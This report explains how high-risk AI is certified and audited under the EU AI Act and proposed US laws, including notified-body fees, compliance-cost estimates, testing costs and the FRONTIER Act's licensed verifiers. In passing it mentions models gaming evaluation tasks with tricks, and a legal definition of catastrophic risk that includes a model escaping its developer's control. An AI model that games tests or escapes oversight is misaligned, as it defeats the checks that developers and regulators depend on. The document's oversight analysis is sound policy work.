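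Annex VII allows the notified body to access the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking the system and made a reasoned request. Trade-secret law still applies to that access. Brundage and colleagues associate white-box access with a high level of assurance for frontier AI, but a camera system could receive its certificate under Annex VII without anyone outside the firm having looked at the weights.

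If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. If it fails, the body must explain why in detail. A failure over training data is likely to be especially expensive, because the firm must retrain the system before applying again.

### After the assessment

Both firms then sign an EU declaration of conformity and put the CE marking on their products. The marking means that the provider considers the requirements met. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears beside the letters. The recruitment software carries the marking without a number, so the letters alone don't prove that an outside body checked a product. Both firms must also register themselves and their systems in the EU database before sale.

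The camera firm's certificate lasts at most four years and can be extended only after a reassessment. The limit is five years for AI in regulated products. During that time, the notified body periodically audits the firm's quality management system. It can also visit the places where the firm designs and tests the cameras, and retest the certified system. No notified body audits or visits the recruitment firm, but both firms must monitor how their systems perform in use and report serious incidents.

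A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. If the recruitment firm starts selling its software to choose employees for dismissal, the purpose has changed. Replacing the underlying model could also count if it affects accuracy or fairness, but moving a button on the screen wouldn't. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider has planned and documented from the start don't count as substantial.

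The recruitment firm judges for itself whether a change requires a new assessment. The camera firm must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. If the camera firm updates its system often, it could therefore have to contact the body often and possibly pay further fees.

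### General-purpose models don't go through notified bodies

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models doesn't require a large language model to have a notified body's certificate before release in Europe. The 2026 amendment can cause confusion on this point because it lists "generative AI systems" among the specialisms a notified body may have. A body with that specialism can assess a biometric system that contains a large model, but it doesn't certify the model separately.

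The provider of the model has the documentation, evaluation and security duties described earlier. The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard because, according to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity. The briefing adds that by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models.

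A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own testing. The evaluators need good information security and expertise in both model testing and the risk concerned. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the test inputs and outputs without their permission.

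A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early and still found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies may use the second exception often because there are so few specialist evaluators. Smaller providers can ask the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, for support or resources to meet the commitment.

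A company that signs the code still needs internal checks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that the company must assign to its own people: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. If the office finds a serious problem, the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers don't need the office's approval before releasing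 a model, so this is supervision rather than licensing.

The amendment gave the AI Office separate powers over certain AI systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model and those inside very large online platforms. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms during an inspection. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must give the work to a notified body, which the provider pays. This arrangement will mostly apply to biometric systems, because most AI in regulated products falls outside it.

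It is hard to judge from the law whether the AI Office has enough people for all this. The amendment requires "adequate resources", and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but neither sets a number.

### The shortage of notified bodies and standards

Before a certifier can assess high-risk AI, a national authority has to examine it and designate it for particular kinds of system, then notify the Commission and the other member states. Only a body that has been through this process may assess conformity under the AI Act, according to *Notification*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. To assess the casino cameras, the body would need the designation code for remote biometric identification and presumably the one for systems that process images and video.

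Certifiers are usually accredited before they are designated as notified bodies, and readers can mistake an announcement of the first for the second. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March 2026 that it was the first body with accreditation for biometric AI under the Act. BSI (2026) obtained a temporary accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council two weeks later. Neither accreditation made its holder a notified body. It is unclear how many bodies member states had designated by early December 2026. Designations are listed in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies.

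*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in setting up the authorities that designate assessors a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Germany's implementing law cleared the upper house of parliament only around July 2026, when TÜV-Verband, in *KI-MIG*, welcomed the plan to concentrate market surveillance in one agency and called for it to be built up quickly. The European Commission has also planned guidelines on how authorities should designate assessors.

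There seem to be no reliable figures on waiting times yet. Suppose, hypothetically, that two notified bodies can each finish 15 biometric assessments a year and 90 systems need one. The last provider will wait three years. It can't join both queues, because it must declare that it has applied to only one body. Nemko's *EU AI Act Notified Bodies* warned of such a bottleneck, though Nemko sells certification services and has an interest in persuading clients to start early.

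Without standards, biometric providers that would have assessed themselves must go to a notified body, which makes the queue longer. Each assessment may also take longer, because the assessor has to work out what "adequate" accuracy means for a casino camera instead of looking it up. Postponing the rules to December 2027 gives standards writers and assessors more time, but the queue could still form if many providers wait until 2027 to apply. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more openness from the organisations that write the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

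For regulated products, the amendment lets existing notified bodies start assessing AI before they are separately designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for that designation. In a position paper written before the final text, BSI (2026) accepted that product laws already require similar checks of independence, impartiality and integrity. Competence seems the weaker point, because someone who has spent a career checking lifts may know very little about neural networks.

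### Should more systems need an outside check?

The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre on digital society, argued in 2025 for wider mandatory third-party audits. Recruitment software shows why someone might want them. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know how the software ranked them and can't compare their result with other people's. The employer may not notice a bias either, since it never meets the candidates the software ranked lowest. If the provider has missed the bias, or found it and played it down, it could affect thousands of people before an authority asks for the file. A notified body could at least demand the data and repeat the tests before the first sale.

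Supporters of self-assessment can reply that the provider knows its software best and remains legally responsible for a false declaration. Authorities can concentrate on systems that cause complaints instead of requiring an inspection of every harmless one. Compulsory audits would also add a bill that small firms may struggle to pay. Most immediately, if the EU can't yet say with confidence that it has enough notified bodies for biometrics, adding recruitment, education and credit scoring would lengthen the queue. Without standards, the assessors would also have little to measure against.

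The reliability of an outside audit also depends on the auditor's incentives. In Gujarat, certified auditors whom the plants chose and paid often passed plants that broke pollution limits. Under Annex VII, the camera firm also chooses and pays its notified body. The assessments that the AI Office oversees are closer to Gujarat's reformed system, because the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the work at once if it does it badly.

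For now, the case for self-assessment depends more on the shortage of assessors than on evidence that providers check themselves well. As a compromise, an authority could re-test a random sample of self-assessed systems, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. This would cost less than third-party assessment of every system.

Under Article 43, the Commission can also extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses without a new law, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. There will be little evidence on how well internal control prevents harm until well after December 2027, when the recruitment firm and others like it have to start assessing themselves.

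## What an assessment costs

The camera firm may have to pay a notified body before it can sell to casinos. The recruitment firm won't, but it will still have to spend money correcting its data, writing a technical file and testing its software. Estimates of what the AI Act costs often don't separate the assessor's fee, the developer's own preparation, and the computing and expert time needed for testing. Assessors charge by the hour or day, and a few publish their rates. The cost of preparation depends on how much of the work a firm already does, and for a small firm it can be far more than the assessor's fee. Testing may cost a few thousand euros for one system and several hundred thousand for another.

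### BSI's price list

BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (October 2025) lists what the certifier would charge for an assessment under Annex VII. BSI doesn't seem to have issued a newer list. It could not yet sell the service when it published these prices, because no member state had designated it as a notified body. Its web page *AI Notified Body Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities* still carried a notice to that effect in May 2026, and it is unclear whether BSI has been designated since.

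| Charge | Price in euros | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Application, up to 10 sites | 6,535 | In advance; no refund if the application fails |
| Application, more than 10 sites | 8,712 to 10,890 | Rises with the number of sites |
| Application, existing clients of BSI's regulatory services | 3,265 | |
| Assessment of quality management | 2,390 a day | In half-day steps |
| Surcharge for a fully on-site audit | 240 a day | If the client refuses a partly remote one |
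| Assessment of documentation, data and model, standard | 4,356 a day | At least three days |
| The same, "dedicated" | 10,925 a day | For a more predictable schedule |
| Annual management fee | 2,720 to 9,630 | Includes 5 to 20 hours of support |
| Further support | 545 an hour | |
| Change to a certificate | 1,088 | More if it takes over two hours |
| Transfer of a certificate to or from BSI | 4,353 | |

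Micro firms get 20% off all these fees, small firms 15% and medium-sized firms 10%, every year. A start-up estimates its own expected size.

A day spent assessing documentation, data and models costs almost twice as much as a day spent on quality management, presumably because fewer people can do the work. When a client applies, BSI decides how many days the assessment needs. For quality management, this depends on factors such as how many staff, sites and AI systems the client has and whether it already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. For the technical file, it depends on how complex the system is, how complete the file is and how often BSI has to ask for more evidence.

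### A worked example

Suppose the camera firm has one site, and BSI needs four days to assess the firm's quality management and five to assess its documentation and model. These durations are guesses, since there is no public record of how long an assessment under the Act takes.

| Item | Standard review (€) | Dedicated review (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 6,535 | 6,535 |
| Four days on quality management | 9,560 | 9,560 |
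| Five days on documentation and model | 21,780 | 54,625 |
| First annual fee, lowest tier | 2,720 | 2,720 |
| **Total** | **40,595** | **73,440** |
| Total for a micro firm, after 20% off | 32,476 | 58,752 |

The review of documentation and model makes up more than half of the standard total, so the total price depends heavily on how long the review takes. If it took ten days instead of five, the full price would rise to €62,375. A first-time applicant whose staff have never written such documentation is more likely to need the extra days. With eight days of review, a micro firm would pay €42,930 in total even after its discount, which is more than a large company would pay in total with five.

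The certificate also costs money after the first year. Suppose the camera firm has three follow-up audits of two days each over the certificate's four-year life, at the same daily rate, and makes one update that takes BSI three days to assess and requires a new certificate. The follow-up audits would add €14,340, the update €14,156 and three more annual fees €8,160. The four-year total would be €77,251 at full price, or about €61,800 for a micro firm. A firm that replaces its underlying model every six months could pay much more.

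### What other assessors charge

No other assessor seems to have published prices for assessments under the AI Act, so the nearest comparison is with medical devices. EU law requires notified bodies for those devices to publish their standard fees, and the Commission collects the fees in a non-binding list, according to Chambers' *Commission publishes updated list of notified bodies standard fees*. The AI Act appears not to require notified bodies to publish their fees.

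TÜV NORD's *List of Basic Fees for Conformity Assessment Services of Medical Devices* (2026) gives an hourly rate of €325 for audits and evaluation reports, or €275 for companies with up to five employees. It adds a flat administrative fee of €1,125 and charges for travel time. Nine eight-hour days would cost €24,525 before travel, about 40% less than the nine-day assessment in the BSI example. A company of five would pay €20,925 for the same nine days. DNV's *List of Standard Fees for Conformity Assessment and Certification Activities* (2025), which covers manufacturers in China, has an application fee of €4,500, compared with €6,535 at BSI.

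The comparison is rough, because a medical-device assessment examines different things and might take far longer than nine days. BSI's prices may also fall if several notified bodies compete for the work, or rise if a long queue forms in 2027.

### The fee as a share of revenue

The same assessment weighs very differently on firms of different sizes. The table applies BSI's discounts to the €40,595 example.

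| Firm | Annual revenue | Fee after discount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro, 5 staff | €300,000 | €32,476 | 10.8% |
| Small, 30 staff | €4 million | €34,506 | 0.9% |
| Medium, 150 staff | €23.2 million | €36,536 | 0.16% |
| Large | €1 billion | €40,595 | 0.004% |

A large company would probably pay more than this. With sixty sites, twelve days on quality management and the highest tier of support, its bill would come to €69,890, which is still 0.007% of its revenue.

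Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a firm can afford. A start-up with no sales but €5 million from investors can pay BSI more easily than an old family firm with thin margins. A large company may compare the fee with the sales of one product. If its casino cameras bring in only €300,000 a year, it may drop them, even though the company as a whole could easily pay the fee.

### The duty to charge small firms less

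BSI's discounts reflect a legal duty under the European Union's AI Act. *Article 62 Measures for providers and deployers, in particular SMEs, including start-ups* (2024) requires whoever sets the fees for a conformity assessment to take account of the needs of small and medium-sized providers, "reducing those fees proportionately to their size, market size and other relevant indicators". The Act's preamble makes clear that this applies to the fees of notified bodies. Under the preamble, the Commission should also regularly review certification and compliance costs for such firms and work with member states to lower them. The preamble specifically mentions translation costs, since a firm may need its documents in several languages.

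Article 62 sets no percentage. On a loose reading, smaller firms must get larger discounts, and BSI's 10%, 15% and 20% satisfy that. BSI's discounts are far too small on a strict reading, under which the fee should fall in proportion to the firm's size. For the five-person firm in the table to pay the same share of revenue as the 150-person firm, its fee would have to be about €470, a discount of almost 99%. BSI also lists no reduction for a small market, which Article 62 mentions separately. A firm making sign-language software for one small country, for example, could have few possible customers however well it did.

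The argument for the loose reading is that an assessor's costs don't fall when the client is smaller. The camera firm's file takes as long to read whether the firm has five employees or five thousand. A notified body that charged €470 for nine days' work would lose money on every small client, and would have to charge large clients more or find a subsidy. It would also have a strong reason to put small clients at the back of the queue, even if its own rules forbade it. The strict reading is therefore hard to put into practice without another source of money.

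But the loose reading makes the duty rather weak, since a 1% discount for micro firms would satisfy it if other firms got none. The word "proportionately" suggests that lawmakers wanted more than a token discount, and 20% off a bill of €40,595 saves a micro firm about €8,100. A national authority or a court may yet say how large the reduction has to be.

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended several other kinds of relief to small mid-caps but didn't change this duty under Article 62. A firm that outgrows the SME definition therefore loses its legal claim to a lower fee. The amendment may indirectly reduce what SMEs and small mid-caps pay, because notified bodies must accept the simplified documentation form from them. A shorter file should take fewer days to read, unless the assessor has to ask for information the form left out.

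The amendment also allows the AI Office to charge a provider it supervises for the full cost of supervision and enforcement in a case, including staff time, if it finds that the provider has broken the rules.

### What preparation costs

The best-known estimates of preparation costs come from a 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In *The AI Act*, a 2022 paper from the consultancy Intellera, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues reproduce the study's calculations and criticise several of them.

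The CEPS study starts with an "AI unit", an application that costs €170,000 to develop. It estimates how long a firm would spend on each of five requirements, using the German government's standard tables for tasks such as filling in forms, checking data and holding meetings. The total is about 343 hours, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work for one person. Giving users information takes the most time (113 hours), followed by work on training data (86 hours).

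At €32 an hour, the 343 hours cost €10,977. The study adds €500 for extra data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 a year for a fifth of an employee's time to supervise the system. The total is €29,277 per unit, or 17% of the development cost. The study lists legal advice among the extra costs, but the published total doesn't include any money for it.

The total cost depends as much on the hourly rate as on the number of hours. A rate of €32 may be fair for an employee who already knows the work. If the recruitment firm has no such employee and pays a consultant €150 an hour, the same 343 hours cost about €51,500.

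The €170,000 figure is also shaky. According to Pellegrino and colleagues, it draws on price guides from two technology companies, which describe what a customer might pay for custom AI rather than directly measuring a software company's development costs. Pellegrino and colleagues would rather predict compliance costs from the number of data sources, the amount and type of training data, the algorithms and the number of users, but they found too little information on any of these to use them.

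The study counts assessment by a notified body separately, at €16,800 per assessment. Of this, €14,400 goes to the assessor for 49 hours of reviewing, testing and auditing, or about €294 an hour, and €2,400 covers 75 hours of the firm's own time preparing the technical file. BSI's standard rate for documentation is about €545 an hour, assuming an eight-hour day. At that rate, the same 49 hours would cost about €26,700, which suggests that the study set the assessor's price too low.

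The Commission used lower figures when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Even the upper figures total only €14,500, less than half the CEPS study's estimate for the requirements alone.

### One firm, four estimates

Pellegrino and colleagues then applied the numbers to a hypothetical company with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and €23.2 million in revenue, 15% of which it spends on research and development. They calculated its costs in four ways.

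| Method | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all revenue as AI units | About €4 million | 17.3% |
| Treat only research and development spending as AI units | €611,000 | 2.7% |
| Add up software subscriptions, staff work and assessment | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with help from publicly funded innovation hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% |

The €4 million estimate is the least plausible. It divides the firm's revenue by €170,000 to get about 136 AI units, then multiplies that by €29,277. This assumes the firm develops 136 high-risk applications a year, but some of its revenue goes to sales staff, customer service and profit. The estimate also adds the €16,800 for assessment only once. If each unit needed its own certificate, assessment would add about €2.3 million.

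Pellegrino and colleagues prefer the estimate of €301,200, which has three parts:

- €146,400 a year for software: €25,000 for managing data, €50,000 for managing AI and €71,400 for quality management;
- €138,000 for staff work, which they set at 4% of research and development spending;
- €16,800 for the conformity assessment.

Replacing the €16,800 with the BSI example for a medium-sized firm, €36,536, would raise the total by less than 7%. A lower assessor's fee would therefore make little difference to the total cost for a firm like this.

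The estimate depends on the 4% figure, which is the middle of a range from 2% to 6%. The ends of that range would give totals of €232,200 and €370,200. The estimate excludes setup costs and the whole risk management system, which the Act requires throughout a system's life. It also assumes that the firm needs a notified body, although the final Act lets the recruitment firm and most other Annex III providers assess themselves. Pellegrino and colleagues tested the approach with several small and medium-sized firms, but called for more research to check it against real costs.

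It also shows why smaller firms may struggle. A company a tenth of the size, with €2.32 million in revenue, would spend €177,000, or 7.6% of revenue, if it needed a tenth of the staff work but paid the same for software and assessment. The true share would probably be lower, because software companies often charge small customers less, but only a very large discount would bring it down to 1.3%.

The model company saves about €72,000 with help from the innovation hubs. Pellegrino and colleagues assume that the hubs would take over all the record-keeping and half the work of informing users, and would make no profit. The hubs would still have to do this work, so part of the bill would pass to whoever funds them.

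### The argument over €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation, estimated that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small or medium-sized firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk system, and lose 40% of its profit. In September 2021, CEPS researchers replied that the think tank had misread their study.

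The €31 billion figure may come from the study's own tables, which give yearly estimates of compliance costs for the whole European AI market under a high and a low forecast of its size. The high estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, but they assume that the rules cover every AI system and that no firm already does any of the required work.

Both assumptions raise the total. The study also includes separate figures that account for what firms already do, and these total €24.2 billion under the high market forecast. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk. Applying that share reduces the total to between €1.2 billion and €3.6 billion over the five years, or between €0.5 billion and €1.6 billion under the low forecast.

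The €400,000 is close to the sum of the study's highest estimate for building a quality management system from scratch (€330,000) and a year's upkeep (€71,400). A firm that makes medical devices already has such a system and would only need to extend it, and a firm with five high-risk products would need only one system for all of them. The warning is more realistic for a small software company that has never worked in a regulated industry, because it may have no quality management system. The 2026 amendment, which lets many small firms simplify parts of the system, should help such a company.

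CEPS seems to have made the stronger case about the total cost, but that doesn't make its estimate of the cost per system reliable. Pellegrino and colleagues think the study probably underestimated costs, because it predates the proposed Act and leaves out risk management. Neither side could count what firms lose when compliance delays a product, or when they pay for an unnecessary assessment because they are unsure whether their system is high-risk.

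### Newer figures

Few firms have had to meet the high-risk rules yet because the rules were delayed, so there are no audited accounts of what compliance costs. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission. The estimate applies to systems already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules, such as Fernlight's X-ray software. Mills expects higher costs for other systems, because their providers have no existing controls to build on. The article doesn't identify the Commission document, and it is unclear whether the figure includes a notified body's fee.

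The EU admits in the preamble to its 2026 amendment that the burden of its rules has been "heavier than expected", partly because the standards were late. A firm that prepares without a standard may have to pay a lawyer to interpret the rules, then redo some of the work when the standard appears.

The main estimates count different things:

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | €9,000 to €14,500 per system | Meeting the requirements, and verification |
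| CEPS study, 2021 | €29,277 per system | Five requirements; no legal advice or risk management |
| CEPS study, 2021 | €16,800 per assessment | The assessor's work and the firm's technical file |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | €31 billion over five years | The whole European economy |
| Pellegrino and colleagues, 2022 | €301,200 a year | One firm of 150 people; no set-up costs or risk management |
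| Mills, 2026, citing the Commission | €23,850 to €40,400 per system | Extra cost for products already under safety rules |

The per-system estimates for 2021 and 2026 can't show how costs have changed, since the kinds of system and probably the tasks are different.

### What it costs to run the tests

Neither BSI's fee nor most estimates of preparation costs include the full cost of testing. The CEPS study allows €5,000 for security tests, which might be enough for a simple system. For the casino cameras, the main cost may be recruiting people to test them on.

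Suppose the camera firm wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its system confuses two different people less than once in 10,000 comparisons. It needs about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. Photographs of 250 people yield 31,125 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in 249 of them. The firm would therefore need more people to reach 95% confidence. It should also test groups separately, since a good average can hide many errors among people with darker skin. If it recruits 250 people in each of four groups and pays them €50 each, it spends €50,000 on volunteers alone. It needs the same number of volunteers whether it sells the system to one casino or a thousand.

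For a large language model, the simplest cost is computing:

computing cost = number of tasks × attempts per task × price per attempt

In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. At that price, 200 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $2,000, which even a small developer could afford.

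Costs rise quickly when the tasks get longer. If an agent works for hours and uses $100 of computing on each attempt, the same 200 tasks cost $100,000. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities may also try several sets of instructions and tools, with and without the model's safeguards. Four such set-ups would bring the bill to $400,000. (The prices in this example are assumptions, but the multiplication is the reason that testing budgets vary so much.)

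A more precise result also costs more, because it requires more tasks. If a model passes half of 100 tasks, its true success rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks. A developer that only wants to know whether its model has improved may accept the wider margin, but a regulator that sets a pass mark may not, especially if the result is close to the mark.

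People often cost more than computing. Specialists have to write the tasks, judge answers that a computer can't score, and notice when a model has found a trick instead of solving the problem. To compare a model with skilled humans, the evaluator must pay humans to do the same tasks. If three people each attempt 50 eight-hour tasks at $100 an hour, their wages come to $120,000. The evaluator can reuse those results for later models until the tasks become too easy and it has to commission harder ones.

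A developer that builds on someone else's model can avoid some of these costs. Fernlight needs to test how well its software finds fractures, but it has little reason to test whether the underlying model could help make a weapon. The large company that trained the model can do that better. But if the company gives Fernlight poor information about the model, Fernlight may have to repeat tests the company has already run.

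The costs of outside testing for the most capable models are largely unknown. METR, Apollo Research and similar groups don't seem to publish price lists, and their contracts with developers are usually confidential. Some costs may never be invoiced, because a developer provides free access to its model or a philanthropist pays the evaluator's staff. Government institutes publish budgets, but dividing a budget by the number of models tested would be misleading, since the institutes also do research. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000, roughly seven to thirteen times the BSI example, but there is no published bill to check the estimate against.

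## Licensed private verifiers and outside audits in the United States

American developers have so far been free to choose whether to pay for an outside audit. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Congress is also considering having the government license private assessors, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and requiring each of the largest developers to hire one.

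### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, including their approach to using outside assessors. They must also disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model, but they may lawfully report that no outsiders did.

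New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same $500 million threshold. Developers above it must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California generally allows 15 days for reporting. New York doesn't require an outside audit either.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

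| Law | In force | Who has the main duties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Not compulsory |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | Not compulsory |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers, apparently on a similar test | Every year from 2028 |

California's revenue test counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates, including sales unrelated to AI. A retailer with $2 billion in sales that trained a frontier model would be above the threshold, while a laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold almost nothing would be below it. Fernlight, with its X-ray software, would be far below the threshold.

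### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six AI developers signed an accord with the White House that commits them to outside audits. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the White House's SI Force set 31 December as the deadline for hiring the auditors. (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.)

The accord has no penalties, and a company that misses the date breaks no law. But Hashim and colleagues say a Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would formalise what the administration already does in practice, so a developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next model probably won't want to be the only signatory without an auditor.

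Hiring an auditor by 31 December is much easier than finishing an audit, since Brundage and colleagues expect even a limited audit to take weeks or months. The promise's value also depends on what the companies ask their auditors to examine. An accounting firm that checks who can log in to a company's servers and a specialist group that tests a model for dangerous abilities could both call their work an outside audit.

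### Who would need an IVO

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed American plan for licensed verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

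The bill has three tiers, and a developer in a higher tier also has the duties of the lower tiers. The monetary tests count amounts from the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
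| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an IVO |

The $5 billion threshold is a three-year total, so a company could reach it with about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times California's threshold. The threshold for a compliance audit is much lower, at $50 million over three years, or less than $17 million a year. The laboratory with $3 billion from investors would therefore need an auditor under the federal bill once it had spent the first $1 billion and its three-year sales had passed $50 million.

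Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. For a company that only just qualifies as large, that would be 1.8% to 3.6% of average annual revenue, but less than 0.2% of what it spends on AI development. The share of AI spending is probably the better guide to what the company can afford.

### The auditor and the verifier

The compliance auditor would check whether a developer followed its own framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework was adequate. Suppose a developer commits to asking its model 50 questions about making nerve agents before each release, and to holding the model back if it answers more than five correctly. The auditor checks whether staff asked the questions every time and what they did when a model got six right. If the records are in order, the company passes. The IVO has to decide whether 50 questions and a limit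 of five are enough, and whether the framework should cover other dangers.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the company substantially followed its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Government licence | Not needed, but the auditor must show competence | Required |
| Timing | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
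| Who receives the full report | The company | The company and the government, at the same time |

The IVO judges whether safeguards meet what the FRONTIER Act calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

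One natural way to apply this is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the damage it would do, and compare the result with the model's benefit. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to society and the worst plausible accident would cost $2 trillion. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $2 billion and the model passes, but at 1 in 50 the expected loss is $40 billion and it fails. Assessors have no test that reliably shows which probability is closer to the truth, so two competent IVOs could disagree about the same model. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

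### What happens after a bad report

The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Its reports would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells. Each regular report starts a short timetable:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections.
2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
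3. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes the report with any permitted redactions.

If the IVO later learns something that overturns an earlier finding, it has seven days to file a supplemental report.

The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for a developer that denies the IVO access or fails to respond to a report. It doesn't expressly fine a developer that responds on time but rejects the advice, although the regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The pressure to follow the advice therefore comes partly from publicity and from the developer knowing that officials have the same report.

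An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and violations could cost $10 million a day.

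Without such an order, a developer could release a model despite a critical report. A large developer must register and pay a fee before it may develop or operate a frontier model. This may resemble licensing, but the registration covers the company's owners and contacts, and the bill sets no safety test for it.

### How the government would license an IVO

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, how it will keep them up to date, how it will handle corrections, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

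An IVO would have more freedom than a European notified body, since it would propose its own methods for meeting a single broad legal test. Without waiting for a standards committee, it could replace a benchmark that models have learned to pass. But two IVOs could use such different methods that the public couldn't compare their reports.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence for any of several reasons:

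- the IVO's plan was materially misleading, or the IVO departed from it in a way that damaged its work;
- the IVO lost its independence from the industry;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards;
- it broke its other obligations.

An IVO can keep its licence after a model's safeguards fail if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure occurred because the developer did not act. This gives the IVO a good reason to document its concerns. It may also encourage long lists of minor recommendations, since each one might protect the IVO later.

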